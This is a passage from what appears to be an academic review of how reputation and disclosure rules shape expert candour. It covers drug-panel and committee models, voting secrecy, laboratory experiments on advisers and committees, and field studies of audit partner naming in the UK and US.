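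If members report inconvenient evidence 20% of the time, the odds in favour of safety are 1.86 to 1 in both stories. The second story has two inconvenient reports of "safe" and one of "harmful", which leaves a net surplus of one, as in the first. The regulator can therefore act on the odds without knowing which story is true.

Lukyanov and Salakhov prove that this holds for a panel of any size, even if more experts lean one way or members' interests are correlated, provided that the interests are unrelated to the truth about the drug. They also prove that the auditor cannot publish less than the count without losing information, as long as reports stay named and members are sometimes but not always candid. These results compare the rules at the same level of candour. If the count makes members more candid than a list of names would, the regulator learns more from it.

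The count is enough only if the evidence in each report, measured in log odds, is the sum of one part that depends on what the member said and another that depends on how he leans. This condition fails if, for example, a member of type A says "yes" 80% of the time when the drug is harmful and 60% when it is safe, while for type B the figures are 30% and 50%. A "yes" from A then suggests harm, while a "yes" from B suggests safety. If a panel has one member of each type and they disagree, their reports favour harm by almost 2 to 1 if A said "yes", and safety by more than 3 to 1 if B did. The count is the same in both cases, so the regulator needs the names.

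This seems most likely to matter when members differ in more than their interests. A toxicologist and a patient advocate, for example, may mean different things by the same vote.

### If the truth never comes out

Lukyanov and Salakhov also consider a market that sees only the reports and whatever the auditor releases, and never learns whether the panel was right. When candour is rare in this setting, experts gain almost nothing in their careers from inconvenient reports, whether conflicts are kept secret or published by name. A lone dissenter looks neither more nor less able, because nobody knows whether he was right.

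The count still provides some return in any panel of two or more. Discrepancies between the reports and the count are evidence about the drug, so the market can use each member's report to check the others. In a panel of ten, the return is about 55% of what secrecy provides when the truth comes out, and it approaches 75% in very large panels.

This result concerns only incentives. Lukyanov and Salakhov do not show that an informative equilibrium exists. With the costs used above, the effect would be too weak to start candour, because if 1 case in 1,000 were expected to be candid, at most about 0.7 in 1,000 would be.

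### What composition disclosure requires

Composition disclosure, which publishes only how many experts have conflicts, can hide who they are only if outsiders can't find out who consults for which company. Kanter and Mankowitz traced the outside affiliations of FDA committee members, and Li and Liu point to the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, a US law on disclosing doctors' financial ties to drug and device makers. Composition disclosure may therefore be least practical in medicine, where the theory's leading examples come from.

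The auditor also needs to know which way each conflict would bias a member on the question at hand, and the public has to trust that classification. A consulting contract might incline a scientist towards approving a company's drug but have no clear effect on his view of its price. Many ties are harder to classify, and some members may have none.

Members must know the rule before they report, but not the count. If they learned that nine of ten colleagues leaned towards approval, their best reports would depend on that, and the formula for g_N would no longer apply. Members also report alone, whereas many real committees discuss the question before voting.

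Lukyanov and Salakhov assume that experts don't know their own ability and don't care what the regulator decides. They also assume that some experts lose almost nothing by being candid, because an equilibrium with little candour has to start with those experts. Finally, they assume that the market judges experts only on ability. If it also punished them for having conflicts, as in Morris's model, an expert with a known conflict might lose trust by giving a convenient report, even though the conflict excused his mistakes. Lukyanov and Salakhov do not model this punishment, which could weaken or reverse the disadvantage of publishing names.

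## Theory: several experts and who gets the credit

A regulator can also hire a second scientist to test the same drug. The second may find something the first missed or hid, and the first may report differently if he knows about the second. When experts have hard evidence, this can make them either more or less candid, depending on whether the market can tell who found what.

### When each expert gets his own credit

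In Bourjade and Jullien's model with two experts, each has his own chance of learning the drug's value. An expert who finds mild harm and hides it still wants the drug approved, but hiding the harm now works only if the other expert doesn't report it. The market judges each expert by his own report, so a blank report damages his reputation as much as it would if he were the only expert. He therefore has less reason to hide evidence.

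In the earlier example, experts find an answer 60% of the time on average and the reputation premium is 1. Suppose two scientists each have a bias of 0.7. If the second reports everything he finds, a harm that the first hides stays hidden only 40% of the time. Hiding it is then worth at most 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 to the first, while reporting it is worth 0.417, so he reports everything. The same reasoning applies to the second. Either scientist alone would have hidden harms down to −0.345.

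Full candour is an equilibrium with two such experts if

(1 − m) · b ≤ G₀

where m is the average chance of finding an answer and G₀ is the reputation gain from reporting one when everyone is candid. In the example this raises the largest bias compatible with full candour from 0.417 to about 1.04.

Other equilibria exist. If each scientist expects the other to hide harms milder than 0.2, each knows that such a harm will stay hidden if he hides it too, so both hide it. Any cutoff between 0 and −0.345 can be an equilibrium for the same reason, so adding a second expert guarantees only that the first is no less candid than he would be alone.

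### When the experts share the credit

Bourjade and Jullien consider an agency that names its experts and explains its decision without saying who supplied the evidence. The market learns that an expert's finding settled the matter, but not whose. In their abstract, they call these reports secret, although outsiders can see that a finding exists.

A finding of harm then raises each scientist's reputation from 0.5 to only 0.548, instead of 0.667, because the other may have made the finding. The second scientist's presence also no longer makes it futile for the first to hide the harm. If the second reports it, the first shares the credit whether or not he reported it too, so his choice matters only when the second is silent. In that case he has the same reason to hide the harm as a lone scientist, and less credit to gain by reporting it.

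Under Bourjade and Jullien's formula, each scientist hides values from about −0.48 to 0. This assumes the market judges each scientist's silence separately. A market that considered both silences together would suspect hiding more, since two honest trials both fail only 16% of the time. It would then attribute the silence less to poor skill, so the scientists would hide harms down to about −0.55.

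| Experts and what the market sees | Values each expert hides | Regulator's gain |
|---|---|---|
| One expert, whether he found something | −0.345 to 0 | 0.088 |
| Two experts, who found something | None | 0.140 |
| Two experts, whether anyone found something | −0.48 to 0 | 0.107 |
| Two experts, nothing | −0.7 to 0 | 0.071 |

The regulator gains from the second expert in each of these cases, because the benefit of an extra trial outweighs the loss from extra concealment. This can change when candor depends more on reputation. If the premium is 3 and the bias 1.25, a lone expert whose findings are public can be fully candid, which is worth 0.100 to the regulator. Two such experts who share the credit hide harms down to about −0.67, and the regulator gains only 0.077 from the pair, even before paying the second one. Composition disclosure doesn't dilute credit like this as long as the reports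 are signed.

### Both at once or one after the other

The regulator could ask one scientist first and call the second only if the first finds nothing. This saves a fee but makes the experts less candid when each gets his own credit. The second scientist knows that the first report was blank and that his own will settle the matter, so he behaves like a lone expert and hides harms down to −0.345. The first scientist can predict that a mild harm will stay hidden if he hides it, so he does the same.

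When two experts each have a bias of 0.7, consulting them in turn lowers the regulator's gain from 0.140 to 0.123 but avoids the second fee in 53% of cases, so it is better if a report costs more than about 0.031.

If the experts' biases differ moderately, the regulator should start with the more biased expert, because he will then know that someone more candid may follow him. With biases of 0.7 and 1.0, the regulator gains 0.123 if it starts with the more biased expert and 0.109 if it starts with the other. The chance of needing a second report is the same either way.

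Consulting experts in turn also helps when they would otherwise share the credit. If the regulator publishes the names and the order, the market can work out who made the finding, because the search stops with that expert. In the example, each scientist then hides harms down to −0.345 instead of −0.48, and the regulator gains 0.123 instead of 0.107 while paying fewer fees. Bourjade and Jullien argue for this ordering informally but do not prove it.

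All this assumes that the regulator does what it announces. Suppose the decision is too urgent to consult the scientists one after the other, and each report costs 0.045. After fees, two candid scientists are worth 0.050 and one alone is worth 0.043, so the regulator should promise to hire both. But the second scientist's trial itself adds only 0.040, which is less than his fee. The rest of his value comes from making the first scientist candid. Once the first scientist believes he has a colleague, the regulator can save money by not hiring one. If scientists expect this, the promise has no effect. Publishing both names at the start would make the promise harder to break.

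When experts share credit, the regulator may want to make the opposite promise and then break it. It would assure a scientist that nobody else will share the credit for his findings, then ask for a second opinion if his report is blank.

### Letting experts talk first

When experts have only opinions to offer, the regulator must also decide whether to let them confer before they report. Journal editors keep their referees apart, while many advisory boards discuss a question and submit one recommendation. Catonini, Kurbatov and Stepanov (2024), in *Independent versus collective expertise*, compare the two procedures for experts who have no stake in the decision, don't know their own ability and want to look accurate once the truth comes out.

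In the earlier example, everyone believes the drug is 90% likely to be safe. If scientists whose impressions are right 80% of the time on average report separately and in public, they all call it safe. Consulting more of them doesn't help, because each is in the same position as a lone expert.

Now suppose two of the experts compare notes and submit a joint report. If both have bad impressions, the chance of harm is 64%. They warn the regulator, because each can then expect an average reputation of 0.450, compared with 0.433 if they don't. If only one has a bad impression, the two opinions cancel out, the chance that the drug is safe is still 90%, and they call it safe.

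With a safe drug worth 1 to society and a harmful one −4, acting on the joint report raises the regulator's average from 0.5 to 0.72. That is as much as it could get from two candid reports that the market never saw. For two experts of average accuracy Q, Catonini and colleagues find that joint reports can be informative as long as the shared belief is no higher than

Q²(2 − Q) / (1 − Q + Q²)

which is 91.4% here, compared with 80% for separate reports.

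Conferring does harm when people are less sure beforehand that the drug is safe. Suppose it is only 65% likely to be safe. Scientists who report separately are now candid, and the regulator does best to approve the drug only if both have good impressions, which is worth 0.36 on average. In a joint report, two scientists who disagree again side with the likelier answer and call the drug safe, just as two with good impressions would. The regulator therefore learns only whether both are worried, and approving the drug unless both are worried is worth 0.12 on average.

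Catonini and colleagues prove that a group never conveys more than two messages in this way, however many experts it has. But both messages become more accurate as the group grows, and a large enough group can contradict even a very strong shared belief. So an institution that must choose one procedure for every case has more reason to let experts confer if it consults many of them.

A joint report conceals what each expert thought, just as shared credit conceals what each one found, yet it can make biased experts more candid. An expert with no stake in the decision picks whichever report gives him the better expected reputation, even if the difference is tiny. A biased expert weighs that difference against what he gains from the decision, so he may choose a different report when the difference in reputation shrinks.

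### When the members vote

The results so far assume only that experts report to a regulator, separately or jointly, and that the regulator then decides. Several well-known results on secrecy assume that members vote and that a rule turns their votes into a decision. These voting results fit drug panels loosely, because an agency may overrule its advisers.

*Decision making in committees* (Levy, 2007) studies committee members who want to look competent. If outsiders see only the decision, members tend to vote for the outcome the voting rule already favors. When a reform needs a supermajority, for example, they vote against it more often, which makes it even harder to pass. If their votes are public, this effect disappears and reforms are more likely to pass.

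Even when only the outcome is public, it can reveal how members voted. If three members must all agree to a reform, its adoption reveals that each of them voted for it, while a rejection is consistent with seven combinations of votes. A member who doubts his own judgement can therefore avoid being singled out by voting against the reform.

Mattozzi and Nakaguma (2022) explain in *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees* that, in Levy's model, able members vote against the expected answer too often when their votes are public, to distinguish themselves from weaker colleagues. Levy concludes that secret voting can produce better decisions than open voting if the committee also has the right voting rule. Changing whether votes are published without reconsidering the voting rule could therefore make decisions worse.

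### A united front

In Levy's model, committee members vote without conferring. Visser and Swank (2005), in *On Committees of Experts*, let members talk before they vote and assume that the market sees the decision but never learns whether it was right.

Suppose two members must both agree before a project can go ahead. The project is worth either 0.9 or −1.1, with equal probability, so on average it is slightly worse than doing nothing. Half of all members are skilled and always judge the project correctly, while the rest are guessing, and no member knows which kind he is. The public would want the project only if both members have a good impression of it, because if they disagree, it is worth −0.1 on average.

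Two skilled members never disagree, so agreement is a sign of skill. If members do what the public wants, approving a project shows that they agreed, which raises each member's reputation from 0.50 to 0.60. Rejecting it may mean that they disagreed, so it lowers their reputations to 0.45. Members who care enough about their reputations will sometimes approve a project when they disagree. With these numbers, they do so if the reputation premium is above about 0.69. At a premium of 1, they approve about 13% of the projects they disagree on.

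Experts who expect the truth to come out tend to side with the more likely answer, but these members lean towards the less likely one, because choosing it takes more agreement. The distortion depends on that difference, so in a committee with an odd number of members it disappears if the public would want the project whenever a simple majority had good impressions. The public then learns equally little about how far the members agreed, whether they go ahead with the project or turn it down.

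Members also have a reason to hide disagreement afterwards. If the market learned that they had disagreed, each one's reputation would fall to 0.33, so both would claim they had agreed all along. The market would have no reason to believe them. Visser and Swank connect this united front with voting at the US Federal Reserve, where only 8% of votes on monetary policy directives between 1966 and 1996 were dissents. Real agreement could also explain why there were so few dissents.

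Publishing votes may reveal little. Swank and Visser argued in 2013, according to Mattozzi and Nakaguma, that pressure for openness leads committee members to meet privately beforehand. A committee that knows it must release transcripts could do the same.

Members can also mislead one another if some care more about their reputations than others. In the two-member example, the one who cares more may falsely claim a good impression of the project to win his colleague's vote. Visser and Swank find that unanimity is the best rule when members can check each other's claims, because the project then needs the consent of whoever cares least about his reputation. When they can't, the choice of rule is harder. Suppose two of five members care little about their reputations and three care a lot. Under unanimity, the three exaggerate, so the decision rests on two honest opinions. If three votes are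 enough, the three who care a lot share what they know with each other, but they are too keen on the project.

Swank and Visser (2018), in *Committees As Active Audiences*, consider committees whose members judge each other by how they deliberate, while the market sees only the decision. Concern for reputation, whether with colleagues or with the market, gives a member more reason to gather information when his colleagues are gathering it. Members therefore still have some reason to come prepared when their deliberations are kept from the public.

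### Biased members and secret ballots

The members of these committees had no private interest in the outcome. Mattozzi and Nakaguma add such interests and also allow members to abstain. Skilled members know the right answer, unskilled ones know nothing, and each member knows which kind he is. The truth comes out later, and a member gets credit only if he voted for the right answer. Under secret voting the market sees only how many votes each side received, so it divides the credit for the correct votes equally among all the members. This dilutes the credit for a correct vote, much as in Bourjade and Jullien's model of two experts.

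Take a committee of three, chosen from a population in which half the members are skilled. Both answers are equally likely to be right, and members are equally likely to favour either. A right decision is worth a to each member, and the one he favours is worth b. Let s be the share of the credit he gets for his own correct vote, which is 1 if votes are public and 1/3 if they are secret. Unskilled members are willing to abstain, leaving the decision to those who know, if

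b ≤ a/2 − 2sR

If unskilled members vote for their interests instead, skilled ones still vote for the right answer as long as

b ≤ a + 1.78sR

Publicity therefore gives a skilled member more reason to vote against his interest, but it also gives an unskilled member more reason to guess, because abstaining earns him nothing. When he guesses, he votes for his interest.

If a is 10 and R is 3, the committee is right this often:

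| Members' bias | Secret votes | Public votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% if the unskilled abstain, 84% if they vote | 84% |
| 12 | 50% | 84% |

With a bias of 2, skilled members vote for the right answer whether ballots are secret or public, so publicity can only do harm, by making unskilled members vote. Secrecy doesn't guarantee that unskilled members abstain, because each has less reason to abstain if he expects the others to vote. With a bias of 12, everyone votes for his own interest when ballots are secret, and the committee does no better than a coin toss. Public ballots give skilled members enough credit that they vote for the right answer instead.

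Mattozzi and Nakaguma conclude that voting should be public where private interests are strong, as in congressional committees, and secret where they are weak, as they may be among technical experts. If the vote totals are secret too, so the market sees only the decision, unskilled members are more willing to abstain because their reputations depend on the committee being right. In the example, the largest bias at which they will abstain rises from 3 to 5.8.

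Publicity can also expose members to people who want a particular result. *Social pressure, transparency, and voting in committees* (2019) deals with members who fear that interested observers will blame them for an unfavourable vote. A little of this fear can improve decisions, so the paper recommends public votes when members fear blame too little and secret votes when they fear it too much. Hiding the members' names gives stronger protection than a secret vote, because an interested party then doesn't know whom to approach. According to *A Capture Theory of Committees*, it can be best to publish only the committee's size when there are few experts to choose from.

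## Laboratory experiments on reputation and secrecy

Researchers who study real experts rarely know what an expert knew when he wrote his report, so they can't tell how much he left out. In a laboratory, experimenters decide what each participant knows and who sees his report, so they can count the lies. They can also change one rule, such as whether outsiders see how a committee voted, and keep everything else the same, which researchers can seldom do with field data. Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, point out that two earlier papers used the same change in discussions at the US Federal Reserve to support different models of reputation.

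Most of the experts in these experiments are students playing for small sums, and their reputations end with the session, often after a single round. The experiments can show whether an incentive pushes people in the direction a model predicts, but not how strongly it would push a scientist with decades of income at stake.

### An expert who wants to look informed

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the model of an expert who has no stake in the decision and wants to look accurate. Their 94 participants at Bocconi University in Milan played 64 rounds as either reporters or evaluators. In each round the computer drew a ball with a coloured shell and a hidden core, and the reporter was asked to report the shell's colour. Half the time the ball came from an informative urn, in which shell and core always matched. Otherwise the shell's colour predicted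 the core's no better than a coin toss. The evaluator saw the report and the core, then estimated the probability that the urn was informative. An estimate of 60% earned the reporter 60 cents, and evaluators earned more for accurate estimates.

Both players knew that blue cores were more common, making up 60% of the total in some rounds and 80% in others. A reporter who saw a blue shell had to report blue, but one who saw orange could report either colour. Shells matched cores 75% of the time on average, so by the limit given earlier, truth-telling is an equilibrium at 60% but not at 80%. Even at 60%, everyone reporting blue is also an equilibrium.

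The table gives the average earnings from each report after an orange shell, and how often experienced reporters planned to tell the truth. The last two rows come from separate sessions with 47 reporters, in which a computer played the evaluator and treated every report as honest.

| Evaluator | Blue cores | Earned by reporting orange | Earned by reporting blue | Truthful plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
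| Human | 60% | 44 cents | 42 cents | 49% |
| Human | 80% | 35 cents | 45 cents | 37% |
| Trusting computer | 60% | 44 cents | 22 cents | 66% |
| Trusting computer | 80% | 29 cents | 38 cents | 34% |

As the theory predicts, reporters were more truthful when the core's colour was harder to guess. But about half of them planned to misreport even when truth-telling could have been an equilibrium. The trusting computer helps to explain why. It was sure to believe reporters, so they earned twice as much by being honest as by misreporting, and two thirds chose honesty. Human evaluators had reason to be suspicious, so reporters earned only 2 cents more by being honest. In a further treatment, reporters faced a computer that began with no view of their honesty and learned from experience, and they treated it just as they treated humans. A truthful equilibrium is therefore of little use unless people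 start out trusting each other.

The averages also hide large differences between reporters. About 41% misreported most of the time at both priors, and 30% told the truth most of the time at both, even when honesty cost them 10 cents. Only 15% switched between the two as the theory predicts. Meloso and colleagues suggest that some people dislike lying.

Evaluators departed from the model too. If reporters often say "blue" whatever they see, a mistaken "blue" is weak evidence that an expert is uninformed. When 80% of cores were blue, reporters' actual behaviour justified an estimate of 44% after such a mistake, but evaluators gave 30%. By my arithmetic—

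which counts all the evaluators' errors, not only this one—such misjudgements cut the gain from misreporting from about 22 cents to 10. Clients who blame every wrong forecast on incompetence may therefore make experts more truthful by accident. Meloso and colleagues suggest drawing clients' attention to experts' records of accuracy, as the website TipRanks does for share analysts.

Every reporter in this experiment had a reputation at stake, so the experiment can't show whether the same people would have been more truthful in secret.

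### What outsiders see of a committee

Fehrler and Hughes compared secrecy with publicity, using committees of two. In each of 20 rounds, 132 students in Zurich formed groups of two voters and an observer. The voters had to decide whether a jar was blue or red, with each colour equally likely. One voter in four was well informed and received a ball of the jar's colour, while the others received a ball that matched the jar 55% of the time. Voters knew whether they were well informed. They first told each other the colours of their balls, then chatted for 90 seconds and voted. The decision was red only if both voted for red.

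The observer then learned the jar's colour and estimated the probability that each voter was well informed. Voters earned more when this estimate was higher, and earned nothing for a correct decision. In some sessions the observer saw only the decision, in others the votes as well, and in others everything, including the chat as it happened.

If the observer sees only the decision, both voters get the same reputation, so they have every reason to share what they know. In the model's most informative equilibrium, they make the wrong decision only when both are poorly informed. This is true of 56% of committees, which then err 45% of the time, giving an overall error rate of 25%.

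If the observer sees everything, no voter wants to look poorly informed. Changing his mind would make him look that way, because a well-informed voter never needs to. Each voter therefore sticks to the colour of his own ball, even if his partner probably knows better. Few committees then agree on red, so they make many more mistakes when the jar is red and fewer when it is blue.

| What the observer saw | Errors, blue jar | Errors, red jar | Errors overall | Predicted overall |
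|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 28% | 26% | 27% | 25% |
| Decision and votes | 16% | 46% | 31% | 25% |
| Decision, votes and discussion | 16% | 51% | 33% | 34% |

Full publicity clearly changed which mistakes committees made. The evidence that it made mistakes more common overall is weaker, since the rise of 6 percentage points is only about 1.3 times its standard error. A principal who mainly wants to avoid wrongly choosing red could prefer publicity. A correct decision was worth three times as much to the observer when the jar was blue as when it was red. Observers earned slightly more from decisions under full publicity, though the difference could easily be chance.

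The chats are more direct evidence that voters were less candid when the observer could read them. When the observer saw only the decision, 92% of voters told their partners how well informed they were, and almost none lied. When the observer could read the chat, only half said anything about how well informed they were, and 51% of those who claimed to be well informed were lying. That is still more honest than the model predicts, since 75% of the claims would have been lies if they had carried no information.

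Poorly informed voters also changed their minds too often under full publicity. When a partner with the opposite colour claimed to be well informed, all of them switched under secrecy and 47% did under full publicity, where the model predicts none would. Switching lowered their ratings by only about 4 points out of 100, because observers gave too much credit to voters who ended up on the right side. Observers generally rated voters too highly. Even after a wrong vote, which proved that a voter was poorly informed, they put the chance that he was well informed at 15% on average under full publicity.

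The results differed most from the model's predictions when the observer saw the votes but not the discussion. The model predicts the same error rate as under secrecy, because voters can share everything in private and then vote together. If so, officials who must publish their votes could avoid the damage from publicity by meeting privately first. In the laboratory, however, error rates were close to those under full publicity. Well-informed voters misled their partners about the colour of their ball 19% of the time, which they never did when the observer saw only the decision. Their own votes would show that they were right, so a partner's mistake would not hurt their reputation. A correct vote also becomes a better sign of skill if poorly informed voters make more mistakes.

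The harm from full publicity in this model depends on voters knowing their own ability. Fehrler and Hughes note that if voters didn't know it, a voter's reputation would be settled once he announced his colour. He would then have no reason to stick to that colour when he voted.

### Credit for a correct vote

The Zurich voters had no personal stake in either colour. Mattozzi and Nakaguma tested their own model, in which members do have such a stake, on 216 undergraduates in Bologna. The students voted in committees of three, and anyone could abstain. Across the committees, half the members knew the right colour and half knew nothing. Each member earned 10 points for a correct decision. The computer also assigned each member a colour, and he earned extra points if the decision matched it, 1 in some sessions and 14 in others.

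Members earned 9 points for a correct vote in the "public" sessions and 1 point in the "secret" ones, and nobody judged their ability. The experiment therefore tests how members respond to credit for a correct vote, but not whether publicity would create that credit. It also exaggerates the difference between public and secret voting, since secrecy cuts the credit to a ninth in the experiment but only to a third in the model for a committee of this size.

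| Reward for the assigned colour | Correct, secret | Correct, public | Last five rounds, secret | Last five rounds, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 85% | 84% | 89% | 77% |
| 14 points | 66% | 78% | 65% | 83% |

When members' interests were strong, public voting led to better decisions, as the model predicts. Informed members whose assigned colour was wrong voted for the right one 79% of the time in public and 41% in secret. When interests were weak, secrecy had a clear advantage only in the last five rounds. But it made uninformed members more willing to leave the decision to others, with 50% abstaining in secret compared with 22% in public.

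As in the earlier example, the model predicts that committees with strong interests and secret votes will do no better than a coin toss. The committees in the experiment did better because many informed members voted for the right colour anyway. But 100 points were worth only €1, and an informed member could gain at most 3 cents by voting for the wrong colour. An expert with a consulting contract to lose would give up much more by being honest.

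### Decisions with and without explanations

Committees often explain the decisions they announce. Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, tested whether such statements matter, using Visser and Swank's model of the united front. Their 282 participants in Rotterdam were either evaluators or members of two-person committees. Each committee could approve a project that would gain 110 points or lose 120, with equal probability, or reject it and get nothing. Two members in three were able and received a correct signal about the project, while the rest received a random one. Members did not know which kind they were.

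Members talked privately and then voted, and the project went ahead only if both agreed. Four evaluators estimated each member's ability without knowing whether the project was good. In half the treatments, members earned up to 100 extra points depending on these estimates. Evaluators saw only the decision in half the treatments, and in the other half they also saw how confident each member said he was, on a scale from "very doubtful" to "very confident".

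Approving a project makes a committee look able. The model predicts that members who are paid for their reputations will approve a third of the projects they disagree about, and that members who are not will approve none. But both groups approved these projects about equally often. Risk tolerance explains some of this, because participants who described themselves as more willing to take risks approved more of these projects.

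Reputation had a much clearer effect on what members said. They called themselves "very confident" 71% of the time when their pay depended on the evaluators and 28% when it didn't. In the model, evaluators should ignore such statements from members with reputations to protect, but the actual evaluators rated a "very confident" member about 22 points higher than one who expressed doubt.

They were right to pay some attention. Renes and Visser measured how much of the initial uncertainty about a member's ability each source of information removed, using entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. As shares of that uncertainty, their estimates are:

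| Members paid for reputation? | Evaluators see | Removed by what they see | Removed by their ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Decision | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Yes | Decision and statements | 5.9% | 0.6% |
| No | Decision | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| No | Decision and statements | 9.9% | 2.5% |

Paying members for their reputations made their statements less informative, but the statements and decision together still gave evaluators about ten times as much information as the decision alone. Evaluators used only a small part of this information. In this experiment, publishing the statements helped outsiders judge the experts but had no detectable effect on the experts' decisions.

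Members misreported their signals to each other in less than 1% of cases, whether or not they had reputations to protect. The well-informed voters in Zurich, by contrast, knew their own ability and could gain by standing out from their partners.

None of these experiments required participants to gather their own information. Renes and Visser describe an experiment by Fehrler and Janas (2021) that did. It compared consulting experts separately with leaving the decision to the group. Experts gathered more information when the principal consulted them separately, but groups were better at combining what their members knew.

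### Telling clients about a conflict

The best-known experiment on conflict disclosure, *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), did not include reputation. Advisers estimated the value of a jar of coins for clients, who then made their own guesses. Clients earned more for accurate guesses, while advisers with a conflict of interest earned more if the client guessed high. These advisers exaggerated their estimates, and did so much more when clients knew about the conflict. Those clients discounted the advice, but not enough, so disclosure left them worse off.

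Unlike clients in the models of disclosure described earlier, these clients didn't make the correct allowance for a bias they knew about. Cain and colleagues offer two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. Advisers who expect a client to discount their advice have a strategic reason to inflate it, and they may also feel morally entitled to do so once they have warned the client. The same researchers examined both mechanisms in later experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

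Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave the advisers reputations. Their 72 participants at Chapman University in California were advisers or clients for 29 rounds. In each round, advisers estimated the values of two jars of coins from pictures. Clients chose between two advisers, usually after seeing their average star ratings from earlier clients, and then picked a jar to keep. An adviser earned 75 cents for each client who chose him, plus 50 cents if that client picked jar A. Clients then learned their jar's value and the other's approximate value, and rated the adviser. Deck and Tracy told clients about the 50-cent bonus in half the sessions.

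Advisers had good reason to protect their ratings, because an extra star made a client about 32 percentage points more likely to choose them. To measure bias, Deck and Tracy compared an adviser's estimates of the same jar with and without the bonus. When clients didn't know about the bonus, estimates were 11 cents lower with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When clients knew, estimates were 52 cents higher with it. Clients would have found this bias hard to detect, since people with no reason to exaggerate misjudged the jars by about $3 on average.

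The evidence for this bias is not strong. The probability of such a gap arising by chance is about 1% in a simple comparison, but about 10% in a stricter test that allows for correlation between estimates from the same adviser. Only 18 advisers took part in the sessions with disclosure. The experiment also does not show that ratings kept the other advisers honest, because every session had ratings. That conclusion rests on a comparison with the 2005 experiment, which used a different task and payments.

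Given the same pair of estimates, clients picked jar A about 10 percentage points more often when they knew about the bonus, perhaps to help the adviser, so they did not protect themselves by distrusting it. They also gave similar ratings for similar accuracy in both conditions, so the ratings did not show the excuse effect, in which a known conflict reduces the damage from a mistake. Advisers may still have expected this effect because they never saw their ratings.

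Other experiments, including Chung and Harbaugh's, favour disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make the adviser's deliberate lying unrealistically obvious. Cain co-wrote the 2005 study, so he is defending his own result, but the distinction between deliberate lying and sincere bias matters for expert advice. A scientist who leans towards a sponsor's drug can often believe his own report, much as an adviser can persuade himself that a jar holds an extra 50 cents.

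Deck and Tracy add that their advisers' fee for being chosen was larger than their bonus for steering the client. They leave open what would happen if the bonus were larger than the fee, or if clients learned less about the jar they had turned down.

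## Field evidence from audits, central banks and peer review

Auditors, central bankers and journal reviewers have careers to protect, unlike students in a laboratory. But researchers seldom know what these experts knew, so most studies measure a proxy for candour, such as the quality of a company's accounts, how often committee members disagreed aloud or how editors rated a review. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat is an exception, because inspectors repeated the auditors' measurements.

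### Naming the audit partner

A listed company must have an accounting firm audit its accounts every year. One of the firm's partners leads the audit and decides whether the accounts deserve a clean report. The company pays the firm, so the partner has a reason to accept flattering figures. In many countries, the report used to name only the firm, so its partners shared the credit and blame for each other's audits.

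In a scandal at the accounting firm KPMG, people used confidential information about which of the firm's audits the regulator planned to inspect. According to *Is Audit Partner Identification Useful?* (2023), KPMG withheld the names of the partners involved, so investors who saw that a company had a new audit partner couldn't tell whether the old one had lost his job or had reached the end of his normal term.

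In the United Kingdom, partners have had to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared UK companies' accounts just before and after the change, with US and other European companies as control groups. One of their measures was discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that comes from accounting estimates instead of cash and that the company's circumstances don't explain. Large discretionary accruals suggest that managers are manipulating the figures and the auditor is letting them.

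In a test with 2,104 observations, these accruals fell by about 4.1% of assets relative to the control group. *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality* also reports that UK companies became less likely to just reach an earnings threshold, another common sign of manipulation. Auditors more often qualified their reports, meaning they stated a reservation about the accounts, which is the closest of these measures to candour. Audit fees also rose, which suggests at least some of the improvement came from extra work.

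The United States adopted a weaker rule. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of listed companies, first proposed in 2009 that partners sign audit reports in their own names. Accounting firms objected that partners were already accountable and that signing would expose them to more lawsuits. Under the eventual compromise, the partner still signs only the firm's name. For reports issued from 31 January 2017, the firm also names the partner in a separate document, Form AP. It can file this on the regulator's website up to 35 days after the audit report becomes public.

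Cunningham, Li and colleagues studied the first year of this rule in *What's in a Name?* (2019). Li also co-wrote the UK study. The team first simply compared the same companies one year before and one year after the change, in samples of 2,203 to 3,226 companies. Discretionary accruals fell, as did a score that predicts misstated accounts. Fees rose, and auditors' verdicts on companies' internal controls appeared to be wrong more often.

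The researchers then checked whether the same changes had happened where the rule made little or no difference. One control group was large companies that had already named their audit partner at the annual shareholders' meeting and put the recording or transcript online. Another was companies whose audit reports came out shortly before the rule took effect. Compared with these groups, companies newly subject to the rule showed no clear change on eight of nine measures of audit quality, but they did become quicker to recognise bad news in their earnings. Audit fees rose by about 4% relative to the companies that had already named their partners, but not relative to those that had reported just before the rule.

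This result could mean that the rule had no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. For discretionary accruals, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.9% of assets to a rise of 1.4%. The UK estimate is more than twice the largest fall in that range, so any US effect on this measure was probably much smaller. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a US study in which Burke and co-authors compared audits before and after the rule and concluded that naming partners had improved them. Both teams found lower accruals after the rule, but only Cunningham's team compared the fall with what happened at other companies, so part of the disagreement comes from the choice of method.

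### Why the British and American results differ

Supporters of signatures argue that signing makes a partner feel responsible, while an entry in an online form does not. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders, made this objection to Form AP. But *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) found no substantial change on several measures of audit quality after the Netherlands introduced a signature requirement. The study used the United Kingdom as a control because it had not adopted the rule at the same time.

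American partners also had more to fear than British ones before anyone published their names. Their shareholders can sue as a group, which Cunningham and colleagues note is not possible in the United Kingdom, and the regulator can penalise individual partners. In Bourjade and Jullien's model, an expert who already reports everything cannot become more candid when his reputation is at stake. If lawsuits and inspections had already made most American partners almost fully candid, publishing their names would make little difference.

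The British rule took effect during the financial crisis, when companies' profits and accounting estimates were changing quickly, and this may also have affected the results. Control groups from other countries remove this problem only if the crisis affected their accounts in the same way. The main American studies use control groups from the same country and roughly the same months.

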